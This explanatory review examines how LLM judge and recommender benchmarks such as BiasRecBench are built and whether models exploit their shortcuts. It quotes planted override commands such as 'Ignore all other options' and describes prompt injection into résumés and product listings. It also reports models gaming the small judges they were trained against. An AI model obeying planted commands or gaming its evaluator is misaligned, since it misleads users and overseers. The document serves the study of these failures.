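# Whether language models exploit patterns in how judge and recommender benchmarks are built

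## Judges, recommenders and shortcuts in test construction

Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, now do two jobs that people used to do. An LLM judge grades other models' answers, and an LLM recommender chooses among products, research papers or job candidates on somebody's behalf. Either can go wrong for reasons unrelated to quality, for instance by preferring whatever carries a famous name. Researchers measure how easily such details sway a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known right answers. Often a program or a second LLM produces the items in bulk from a few patterns. If those patterns point to the right answer, a model can score well without judging quality.

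### What judges and recommenders do

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of LLM judges and described three ways of using one. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution to check against. In one example, two chatbots answered a question about how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One repeated a phrase about the money supply, and the other explained interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, picked the second answer and gave its reasons in a few sentences. Across the paper's human ratings, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed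 with each other.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgements as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs per question and twenty make 190. Single scores require fewer judgements but shift more when the judge changes. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that both forms remain standard. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise verdicts mostly serve to collect preferences for training, while single scores suit work such as marking students' solutions against a rubric.

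"LLM recommender" has two senses. In the older one, a recommender ranks items for a particular user from past behaviour, such as ordering films by how likely someone is to watch them, given what they have already watched. In the newer one, the model gets a request and a list of candidates and must name the single best. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, use the newer sense and contrast it with "soft" ranking because an automated system may act on the one choice with nobody checking it. Test items of the newer kind are easy to produce because each has a single right answer by construction, whereas a ranking has none apart from what the user went on to do.

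### How a template-built item works

Suppose a shopper wants a steel kettle that holds 1.7 litres and switches itself off. Kettle A meets all three conditions. Kettle B has no automatic switch-off, and kettle C holds only one litre. The benchmark counts A as correct (the gold option) and B and C as wrong (the distractors). The test builder records which kettle the model picks, then adds "The choice of award-winning chefs" to the description of B and asks again. The phrase changes nothing about the kettle, so if the model switches from A to B, the endorsement swayed it. Adding such a cue is called bias injection, and the option that receives it, here B, is called the marked option.

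The builder makes a thousand items by swapping in toasters, lamps and suitcases and drawing the endorsement from a short list. A template is a fixed phrase, pattern or procedure used in this way to produce many items. Generative rewriting is the alternative to a fixed phrase: a second LLM works the endorsement into the description in its own words.

In all 1,000 items, the endorsed option is wrong. With three options, someone who has not read the shopper's request can rule out the endorsed one, guess between the other two, and be right half the time instead of a third. With two options, they would be right every time. In general, ruling out the endorsed option raises the accuracy of blind guessing from 1/M to 1/(M−1) for a list of M options, so the gain is small for a list of ten (from 10 to 11.1 percent).

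In a bias test, this cue can push the score either way. An endorsement lowers the model's score if it attracts the model, but raises it if the model treats it as the mark of a planted option. A model that picks A every time may therefore have ignored the endorsement or used it as a clue. This concern applies to BiasRecBench, which Tang and colleagues built by planting irrelevant claims in worse options. They mix fixed phrases with generative rewriting to stop models from "exploiting easily identifiable bias patterns".

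A shortcut is a pattern that yields the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide shortcuts by origin. Some come from general knowledge. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without the photograph because refrigerators vary little in height. Others are statistical regularities of the test itself, as when the endorsed kettle is always a wrong answer.

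Contamination means that the test items, or close equivalents, were in the model's training data, so the model may remember the answers. Unlike a shortcut, memorised answers don't help with new items from the same template.

### The 2018 experiments

The standard way to look for shortcuts is the partial-input test, which scores a model that sees only part of each item. In the procedure described in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), researchers choose which part to keep, remove everything else from the training and test items, train a new model from scratch on the stripped training items, and score it on the stripped test items. Any accuracy above chance must come from the part they kept.

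The method became well known through work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item has a premise ("Two dogs are running through a field") and a hypothesis ("There are animals outdoors"). The label says whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral), so the question makes no sense without the premise. For the largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

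Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and word pairs. Around the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small neural network on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. Both papers compared their results with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

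| Accuracy (%) | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The clues came from how people write when they have to work quickly. To contradict a caption about some activity, workers wrote that the people in it were sleeping. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times in the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, 88 percent of them in contradictions, as were all 52 occurrences of "Nobody". Neutral hypotheses were longer because workers added a reason or a purpose. The instructions also produced clues. SNLI's workers saw the dogs in the field as a worked example, and "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

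The hypothesis-only classifier beat the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label, on six of the ten datasets. On one of the six it scored 86.6 percent, while the best published result for systems that read both sentences was 80.6 percent. Part of that score came from knowledge of the world, since a hypothesis that experts were sentient is likely to be true regardless of the premise.

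These experiments are old, and the models whose scores they called into question are long out of use. But the problem remained when LLMs wrote the hypotheses instead of people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all several generations old by December 2026. Classifiers that saw only these hypotheses scored between 86 and 96 percent, compared with 72 percent for the same kind of classifier on the human-written originals. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs.

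### Three claims in one phrase

"Models exploit the benchmark" can mean that a pattern exists in the items, that a model can learn the pattern from similar data, or that the model under test relies on the pattern when it sees the whole item. People treat these claims as interchangeable, but each requires different evidence.

A rule or classifier that beats guessing while ignoring what the task is about is enough to show that a pattern exists, without testing an LLM. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a recent example from benchmarks that ask which step of an automated run caused its failure. Where few failures have a real decisive step, a rule that always names the last step is almost always right. Failing to find such a rule or classifier is much weaker evidence that no pattern exists. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one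 code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the two together revealed the label. A model that read both sentences could score 100 percent, but no partial-input test, which uses only one of the sentences, could detect the code. In a more extreme version, which kept the code words and dropped the sentences, every partial-input test would score at chance. A milder form of the problem appeared in real data, where giving a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, even though a noun such as "camera" doesn't help a person judge whether a boy is crying.

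To test whether a model can learn a shortcut, one trains it on items built the same way, then tests it both on matching items and on items that lack the pattern. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) does this for fact-checking, where a model reads a claim with some evidence and answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The easiest way to make a "not enough information" item is to put a placeholder where the evidence should be. A model trained on such items recognised them perfectly, but it recognised none of 54 human-confirmed examples in which the evidence was on topic but inconclusive. More worryingly, the LLM Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled inconclusive evidence well before any such training, but its performance collapsed afterwards in each of five runs. The placeholder is a deliberately extreme case, but it shows that training on a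 shortcut can displace an existing ability.

Reliance is the hardest to establish, and the early papers inferred it too readily. Gururangan and colleagues split the test into items their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. But a model using only those clues would have scored close to zero on the second group.

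In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models trained on flawed data ignore the premise. They took items that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had solved, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. On the SNLI items, a full model trained on the flawed data gave the new label in 76 to 90 percent of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so in only 42 percent, so the model did rely somewhat on the clues in the hypothesis. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this test by swapping in a random premise and counting how often the answer changed. Across ten datasets, how much models relied on partial inputs depended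 mainly on the data. GPT-3's answers depended less on the swapped part as the number of worked examples in its prompt grew, even while its test accuracy rose.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested all three claims on one benchmark with LLM judges. The judges read the log of a program playing a text game and named the step where it went wrong. The benchmark's builders had produced the errors by inserting an instruction into one step of each run, which also left the later steps without written reasoning. The pattern exists, since naming the last step with any reasoning is right in 310 of 311 runs. It is also learnable, since small models fine-tuned (trained further) on the labels scored between 99.7 and 100 percent, about 41 points above GPT-4.1.

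To test whether judges found the error by noticing where the reasoning stopped, Xu and Gao left the error in place and filled the empty steps after it with plausible reasoning. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. Among the judges that were not fine-tuned, GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. The extra text may account for these losses, because a classifier that could not see where the reasoning stopped also lost 9.0. The judges without fine-tuning had also scored below 60 percent on the original logs, where the shortcut was nearly perfect, so they had not been using it. This is one benchmark with one way of inserting errors, but it is good evidence that a model may not rely on an obvious, easily learned pattern.

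### Who does the exploiting

"Models" is also ambiguous, since it can mean recommenders or judges. An LLM recommender that answers kettle questions can exploit the template by avoiding the endorsed kettle. When an LLM judge is under test and the benchmark always plants its cue in the worse of two answers, the judge can similarly vote against the cue. In both cases the weakness is in the test, and moving the cue to the gold option or the better answer would expose the shortcut.

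A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit that judge without ever seeing a benchmark of judges, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Having a different and better judge score the same answers can reveal this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small judges earned ever higher scores from those judges, while their scores from a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b, fell very low. Training against judges that reason before they score made the decline milder but did not prevent it. Adding more judges may not help if they share a weakness. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a doubt shared by several judges led the trained model to refuse to answer, and using a jury of judges did not prevent this.

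## BiasRecBench: planting irrelevant claims in the worse option

Tang and colleagues published BiasRecBench in March 2026 to test LLM recommenders on choosing research papers to accept, products to buy and candidates to hire. The items work like the kettle example but typically list five options. The researchers used 200 items in each of the three domains, ran each setting three times and averaged the results.

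### How an item comes about

The paper items are based on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The shopping items come from a public set of Amazon searches and product listings, and the recruitment items come from résumés scored against job descriptions.

The central step is to set how much better the gold option is than the others. If it is far better, a capable model picks it whatever the other descriptions claim, making the model look more robust than it would in a closer contest. If the options are equally good, no choice is wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore make the gold option better by a small, countable margin. In recruitment, the gold candidate meets all three criteria (education, skills and experience), and the rivals meet two.

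The next step is bias injection. Some cues can be used in any domain: changing an option's position, padding its text, adding a command to the model ("Ignore all other options"), or adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the lab runs on solar power. Other cues are tailored to the setting. Authority claims are used in all three domains, popularity claims in papers and shopping, sales offers in shopping, and claims of urgency or of a famous brand in recruitment.

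Tang and colleagues add the cue either by inserting a fixed phrase from a list or through generative rewriting. The fixed phrases include a claim that a paper's code has more than 12,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the label "Amazon's Choice" for a product. They mix the two methods to make the cues harder to recognise, but they ran no experiment comparing the two.

### The four measures

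For item i of N, let g be the gold option, m the marked option, a the model's choice before injection and b its choice afterwards. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

- Clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[aᵢ = gᵢ]
- Accuracy after injection = (1/N) Σ 1[bᵢ = gᵢ]
- Bias success rate = (1/N) Σ 1[bᵢ = mᵢ]
- Robustness rate = (1/N) Σ 1[bᵢ = aᵢ]

The robustness rate is the share of choices that stayed the same, whether right or wrong, so it can reflect changes that accuracy doesn't. When authority claims were added to the paper items, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 32.5 points and its robustness rate was 67.5 percent. This means 32.5 percent of its choices changed, all from right to wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points, but 16 percent of its choices changed, so some of the changes left accuracy the same or corrected a mistake.

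The bias success rate needs a baseline, because a model may pick the marked option even without the cue. In one recruitment experiment, before the cue was added, GPT-4o chose the gold option in 85.0 percent of items and the option that would later receive the cue in 13.0 percent, so that one option accounted for nearly all its errors. The cue seems to go to the gold option's closest rival, which makes many items effectively a choice between two options even though the list is longer.

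### How far the models moved

Authority and popularity claims did the most consistent damage. The table gives accuracy before and after injection.

| Accuracy (%) | Papers, authority | Papers, popularity | Shopping, popularity | Recruitment, authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 → 60.0 | 92.5 → 67.0 | 86.5 → 62.5 | 64.5 → 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 → 57.0 | 90.0 → 78.0 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 83.5 → 41.5 |
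| GPT-4o | 94.0 → 84.0 | 94.0 → 86.0 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 82.0 → 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 → 68.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 | 89.5 → 71.0 | 80.0 → 74.5 |

In shopping, popularity claims lowered every model's accuracy by at least 18.5 points. Tang and colleagues report the largest drop as 24.5 points, for Gemini 3 Pro, but the two accuracies they give for that model differ by 28.5 points. The effect of commands varied more by model. In shopping, they lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 86.5 to 40.5 percent, but DeepSeek-R1's by only 1.5 points. Some cues did not lower accuracy, and all four models were more accurate when urgency claims were added in recruitment.

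Small differences in these results mean little, because with 200 items an accuracy near 90 percent has a sampling error of about four points either way. Gemini 3 Pro's clean accuracy in recruitment also varies from 56.5 to 91.0 percent depending on which cue the researchers were about to inject, even though the clean items contain no cue. Something else must differ between those runs, so it is hard to compare this model's losses across cues. The 38-point fall on papers is too large for either problem to explain.

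To check that the narrow margin matters, Tang and colleagues repeated the recruitment test on GPT-4o with rivals that met one criterion instead of two.

| GPT-4o's accuracy in recruitment (%) | Gold option ahead by one criterion | Ahead by two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority claim | 85.0 → 73.5 | 98.5 → 99.0 |
| Brand claim | 85.0 → 78.0 | 98.0 → 98.0 |
| Command to the model | 85.0 → 61.5 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
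| Stray remark | 85.0 → 71.5 | 98.5 → 98.5 |

With the wider margin, accuracy stayed at 98 percent or above under every cue. A benchmark with easy items would have found GPT-4o immune.

Reasoning usually raised clean accuracy, but it did not reliably reduce the loss from planted claims. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason step by step. The reasoning model resisted commands in shopping far better, with accuracy falling from 91.0 to 45.0 percent, while the ordinary model's fell from 89.5 to 8.5 percent. Popularity claims lowered both models to 66.5 percent, although the reasoning model had started five points higher. With authority claims in recruitment, the reasoning model lost 12.7 points and the ordinary model lost 3.3.

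A prompt warning GPT-4o to form its own view before looking at what others think, check authority claims, discount prestige and treat embedded instructions as information worked better. The loss from popularity claims in shopping shrank from 19.5 to 8.5 points, and the loss from authority claims in paper review shrank from 10.0 to 3.5. But the warning describes the kinds of cue the researchers planted, and no item tests whether a warned model still gives credit to endorsements that deserve it. Fine-tuning two small models on 50 examples also helped in most settings.

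### Are the claims really irrelevant?

All of this counts as bias only if the planted claims should have no weight, which is doubtful for many of them. The fixed phrases include claims that a paper is a finalist for a best paper award and that three senior area chairs, who oversee a conference's reviewers, recommended it. A person choosing between two similar papers would reasonably take either claim as evidence. The urgency phrases for recruitment include claims that a candidate is asking for 20 percent less than the market salary or can start at once, and most employers would care about both.

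Suppose a model reads two papers and puts the probability that A is better than B at 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2. Suppose also that an award note is three times as likely to appear on the better paper as on the worse one. If the note appears on B, the odds become 3 to 6, and B is now the sensible choice. If the model had started at 95 percent, the odds would have moved from 19 to 1 to 19 to 3, and A would still be well ahead. A perfectly rational reader would therefore behave as GPT-4o did in the margin experiment, changing its choice only when the options were close in quality.

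This defence doesn't apply to commands or stray remarks, which give no information about the candidate, so these failures are the hardest in BiasRecBench to dispute. At the narrow margin, GPT-4o lost 23.5 points to commands and 13.5 to stray remarks, more than the 11.5 it lost to authority claims.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, make the same distinction for shopping agents, warning that influence alone does not show irrationality. They gave models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how much the sentence is worth to the model. For GPT-4o, an endorsement by audio experts was worth 19.8 percent of the price of headphones. The same endorsement was worth only 1.9 percent on a coffee machine, where an endorsement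 by experts in the relevant field was worth 21.6 percent. GPT-4o was therefore responding to what the claim said, not simply to the mention of an expert.

The same model also failed where no such defence is available. It would pay 22.3 percent more for headphones described as kept by nine buyers in ten than for equivalent ones described as returned by one in ten, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Llama 3.3 70B was indifferent between them. Buecheler and colleagues also found that how often a cue changes a model's choice is a poor guide to the cue's strength. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with a scarcity notice 95 percent of the time and the one with the nine-in-ten wording 72 percent of the time, yet the scarcity notice was worth only 1.6 percent of the price. A cue that changes many of BiasRecBench's choices between options of similar quality may likewise be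 too weak to overcome a larger gap in quality.

The line between endorsement and evidence depends partly on definition. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on what biases readers of news, counts an appeal to authority as a bias trigger only if the credential replaces evidence, so quoting an expert on the results of her own study doesn't qualify. The skincare claims in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias, show that the shift from endorsement to evidence can be gradual. The mildest authority claim mentions a dermatologist's input, and the next strongest cites a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants, which a careful buyer should want to know about if it took place.

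The credibility of such a claim depends on who made it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned badges to products in a mock online shop. The platform's own "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to 24.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1 and 42.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to about 8 or 9 percent. The researchers conclude that the models treat the platform's endorsement as a credible signal, much as human buyers do, and give less credence to advertising.

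In BiasRecBench, though, "Amazon's Choice" is plain text in a product's title or description, where a seller could have typed it. Trusting such text is risky. In *Toolflation* (2026), a simulated market for software tools, LLMs acting as sellers were told only to compete, and whichever model played the sellers, their claims grew to exceed what the tools could do. This is the best argument for Tang and colleagues' premise that an unverified claim in the seller's own words deserves little weight, even if the same claim would be good evidence from someone else. The argument applies less well to a note that appears to come from a conference's organisers, because the model can't check who wrote it.

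### Is the gold option really better?

The paper's worked example casts doubt on the other half of the premise, that the gold option deserves to win. The search is for a stainless steel deep frying pan. Option A, the gold option, is a 12-inch, three-layer stainless steel pan that can go in a hot oven. Option E is a "Stainless Steel Deep Frying Pan", 5.5 inches high, with a lid. Before the researchers added best-seller labels to E, DeepSeek-R1 called both pans excellent and chose A for its even heating. Afterward, it chose E, citing the labels and the features that suit deep frying.

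The labels clearly had an effect, since nothing of substance about either pan had changed, but it is much less clear that the new choice was a mistake. In the Amazon data behind the shopping items, people had classified products by how well they fit a search. According to *eCeLLM* (2024), an "exact" match meets every specification, while a "substitute" misses some but can serve the same purpose. Judging by the printed descriptions, E meets the specifications at least as well as A. One example can't show how many of the 200 shopping items have this problem, but Tang and colleagues chose this one to illustrate a bias-induced failure.

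Allouah and colleagues argue that ordinary shopping has no single right product. When they needed a correct answer, they made listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. Some models still chose wrong. For example, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9 percent of the time when the price difference was small.

For paper review, *Prestige over merit* (2025) uses identical texts, so it doesn't have to decide which paper is better. GPT-4o-mini reviews each paper under randomly assigned, invented author names and institutions, so any difference in the scores must come from those names. The paper also cites an audit in which LLM reviewers of machine-learning papers consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. BiasRecBench's results fit this pattern because most authority phrases in its paper items also name a prestigious lab,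 programme or prize, even if the exact size of the drops depends on debatable gold options.

### Newer models and firmer right answers

All four main models in BiasRecBench are out of date as of December 2026. Other studies use different items, but they show that later models also have the weakness. Some of these studies have a stronger basis for calling a choice wrong.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, including GPT-5, on pairs of products in a simulated shop. A persuasive line under a product's title raised GPT-5's chance of choosing it by 13.4 percentage points with the original products, 21.7 points when the ratings were equal, and 53.3 points when the prices were equal too. The effect also grew for most of the other models, which resembles the result of the margin experiment. With the original pairs, the line raised people's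 chance of choosing the product by 9.9 points. These effects are an imperfect measure of bias, because the lines included "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real advantage, and neither product was the right answer. Telling the models that the user distrusts expert recommendations almost removed the effect, which is consistent with the success of Tang and colleagues' warning.

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines wrong choices more clearly. Each of its 600 cases contains explicit requirements, and the study records whether the model's top recommendation breaks one. GPT-5.5 rewrote the seller's page for a product that was not the best choice, while the other sources stayed truthful. A control page had the same layout but kept the supported claims and the product's main drawback, to rule out extra length and tidier formatting as explanations for the result.

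One kind of rewrite, similar to BiasRecBench's popularity claims, adds praise of little relevance and makes the product more prominent, without false claims about its fit. With this rewrite, the promoted product entered Gemma 4 31B's top three in 79.3 percent of cases, up from 3.4 percent with the truthful rewrite. The share of top recommendations that broke a requirement rose from 16.9 to 75.3 percent. It is hard to argue that the model was weighing evidence sensibly, because popularity cannot make up for the lack of a feature that the buyer said was essential.

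Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most robust of the four models in the study, ranked the promoted product in its top three 72.6 percent of the time, up from 4.6 percent. These figures are averaged over eight realistic kinds of rewrite, some of which included false claims. A defensive prompt worked less well than the warning had for GPT-4o, lowering the figure for Gemma only from 79.6 to 64.5 percent. Making the model list the supporting and conflicting evidence before it ranked the products helped more. For Qwen3.6-27B, this cut the figure from 78.3 to 39.1 percent, still far above the 8.1 percent with truthful pages.

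Models can also favour the worse option when nobody has planted text in it. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the real web for products, accommodation and research papers. An LLM judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one result met exactly one requirement fewer than the other and the model selected only one of the two. This gap is much like the one-criterion margin in BiasRecBench's recruitment items. When the worse result came from a website the model favoured and the better one from a website it avoided, the model selected the worse one a median of 68 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the websites were reversed.

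To test whether the website's name caused this, Song and colleagues swapped the names and left the content unchanged. In shopping, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the same product 38.5 points more often under a favoured name, and GPT-5.6-Luna 27.0 points more often. This was partly because the models used the name to infer missing information. When a listing gave no price, they sometimes reasoned that a certain shop is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 points, but did not remove it.

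A further experiment shows that models can learn to treat a shop's name as a sign of quality. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products and attached invented shop names to them. If a particular name accompanied the better product in 80 percent of the training pairs, the models later picked that shop between 70.1 and 75.1 percent of the time when both products were equally good. They picked it about half the time if the name had accompanied the better product in half the pairs, and no more than 28.5 percent of the time if it had done so in 20 percent.

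## Whether BiasRecBench's planted phrases give the answer away

The small models that Song and colleagues trained learned to avoid a shop's name that had accompanied the better product in only 20 percent of the training pairs. In BiasRecBench, the cue never accompanies the better option, so the rule "the marked option is wrong" holds for all 200 items in each domain. Tang and colleagues did not test whether models use this rule. The only evidence is their published accuracies, which are averages and can't show what happened on any single item.

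### A rule without exceptions

Ruling out the option with the planted phrase raises the accuracy of a random guess among five options from 20 to 25 percent. A capable model can gain much more. If it has narrowed the choice to the gold option and one close rival, and the rival contains the planted phrase, ruling out the rival leaves only the gold option.

The marked option is often easy to find. The published lists contain five to eight fixed phrases for each type of cue, including six commands for recruitment and eight authority claims for papers. Many of the shopping and recruitment phrases are set off by brackets or asterisks. A simple program could search for these phrases, though it would miss the cues that a second LLM had worked into the description. That rewriting changes only the wording and leaves the endorsement on a wrong option, so a model that recognises endorsements by their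 meaning can still rule out the endorsed option.

The four main models all predate BiasRecBench, so none of them can have learned the rule from it. If they avoided marked options, they must have learned to do so elsewhere, perhaps from training data that describes commands hidden in documents as a trick.

### Where accuracy rose

If a model followed the rule, its accuracy should rise after injection. Tang and colleagues report 72 comparisons for the four main models, excluding changes of position, which add no text. Accuracy fell in 52, rose in 19 and stayed the same in one. Only six of the rises were larger than five points, and five of those were in recruitment.

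Gemini 3 Pro showed by far the largest change. When the researchers planted commands in recruitment items, its accuracy rose from 67.5 to 94.5 percent. Its robustness rate was 71.0 percent, so 29 in every 100 choices changed. For accuracy to rise by 27 points, at least 27 of those 29 choices must have gone from wrong to right, and at most one from right to wrong. A cue that only made the model's choices less stable would have turned more right choices into wrong ones.

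Urgency claims had a smaller but equally one-sided effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6.5 points, GPT-4o gained 4.0 and DeepSeek-R1 gained 8.0. For each model, the share of choices that changed equalled the gain, so every change was a correction. Smaller models gained far more, with Llama-8B rising from 44.67 to 64.00 percent and Qwen-32B from 59.33 to 78.67, but many of their other choices also changed.

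### How much of the rise elimination could explain

Let a be a model's clean accuracy and s the share of its clean errors that fall on the option later marked. Suppose the model rules out the marked option and otherwise chooses as before. The only choices that change are those it would have given to the marked option, which make up (1 − a)s of all items. At best, every one of them moves to the gold option, so

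gain in accuracy ≤ (1 − a)s

Tang and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate s only for GPT-4o. In the experiment on quality margins, its clean error rate was 15 percent, and 13 of those 15 points came from choosing the option later marked, so s was 13/15, or 87 percent. If Gemini 3 Pro's errors, at a rate of 32.5 percent, were split the same way, elimination could add about 28 points, just above the 27 observed. If they were spread evenly over the four distractors, it could add only about 8.

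Dividing the observed gain by the clean error rate gives the smallest s at which elimination could explain the whole rise.

| Recruitment items | Accuracy (%) | Choices changed (%) | Smallest s needed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, commands | 67.5 → 94.5 | 29.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, urgency | 80.0 → 88.0 | 8.0 | 40 |
| Qwen-32B, urgency | 59.33 → 78.67 | 38.7 | 48 |
| Qwen-14B, urgency | 48.00 → 71.33 | 50.7 | 45 |
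| Llama-8B, urgency | 44.67 → 64.00 | 60.0 | 35 |

All of these values are above 25 percent, so elimination is a full explanation only if the models' errors cluster on the option that later receives the cue. GPT-4o's did in the margin experiment, but other results for the same model give a lower s. When Tang and colleagues added authority claims to recruitment items in the main experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.5 points while its bias success rate rose by 14.0. The other 5.5 points must have come from the unmarked distractors, so these accounted for at least 5.5 of the 18 points of clean errors. That means s is at most 69 percent, which would allow Gemini 3 Pro a gain of less than 23 points. For GPT-4o on papers with authority claims, the same calculation gives an s of at most one third. Applying one model's value of s to another model is therefore risky.

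The bias success rate would answer this much more directly. If Gemini 3 Pro's rise came from elimination, its choices of the marked option must have fallen by at least 27 points. Tang and colleagues did not report that rate for Gemini 3 Pro, but they did for GPT-4o with urgency claims in the margin experiment. GPT-4o chose the marked option 13.0 percent of the time before injection and 12.0 percent afterwards, whereas a model following the elimination rule would have dropped to zero. Its accuracy also fell by one point, so the four-point gain from the main experiment did not recur.

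### Other reasons for a rise

Gemini 3 Pro's gain in recruitment, from 67.5 percent clean to 94.5 percent with commands, may come more from an unusually low clean result than from the commands. Its clean accuracy differs across all seven comparisons, while each of the other main models has the same clean accuracy in six of the seven. Its best clean result is only 3.5 points below its result with commands. If something lowered the 67.5 percent result, the commands may have had almost no effect.

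Gemini 3 Pro did not avoid commands everywhere, either. They raised its accuracy by 4.5 points in shopping but lowered it by 14.0 points on papers, possibly because some of the paper commands are disguised as notes from the conference's organisers, which may be easier to believe. In recruitment, commands lowered the other three main models' accuracy by between 20.5 and 39.0 points, so these models were following the commands far more often than using them as a clue. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, likewise found that a planted command moved both strong and weak candidates up the rankings of the two models they tested.

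When a model does avoid a command, doing so may be reasonable. An employer who found an instruction to the screening software in a résumé could fairly doubt the applicant's honesty. A model that rejects the applicant for that reason gets the item right without comparing qualifications, but it isn't exploiting anything specific to how the benchmark was built, since it would do the same with a real résumé.

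Urgency claims may make models less likely to choose a product for a similar reason. *Incumbent Advantage* compared an unknown brand with a famous one, keeping their specifications identical and adding sales language to the unknown brand. The unknown brand won about 4 percent of the time without this language. With a scarcity claim, it won 0 percent with Claude Sonnet and 1 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, but 32 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Overstated evidence could also backfire. With Claude, the unknown brand won 55.0 percent of the time when its authority claim was moderate, but only 8.8 percent when the claim was aggressive. Neither product was the right answer, so Claude had no answer pattern to exploit.

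The mock shop of Allouah and colleagues provides cleaner evidence because they assigned scarcity tags at random, so the tag's effect can be separated from that of product quality. The tag made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose a product. They estimate that it would reduce a 10 percent chance of selection to about 7.3 percent. The effects on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were too small to distinguish from zero. A slight tendency to avoid sales pressure could therefore explain the small gains in BiasRecBench. It is a less convincing explanation for gains of around 20 points, although claims about a job candidate's deadlines may affect models differently from a stock notice.

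A planted claim can also make a model check something it would otherwise have missed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether another program had completed a task. The researchers added a note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. Where the judge had originally been wrong, the note sometimes led it to the right verdict, and about a third of these corrections came from better investigation. In the rest, the judge changed its mind without a better reason. BiasRecBench's cues point towards a wrong option, but they could still prompt a model to re-examine the candidates.

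### The fine-tuning experiment

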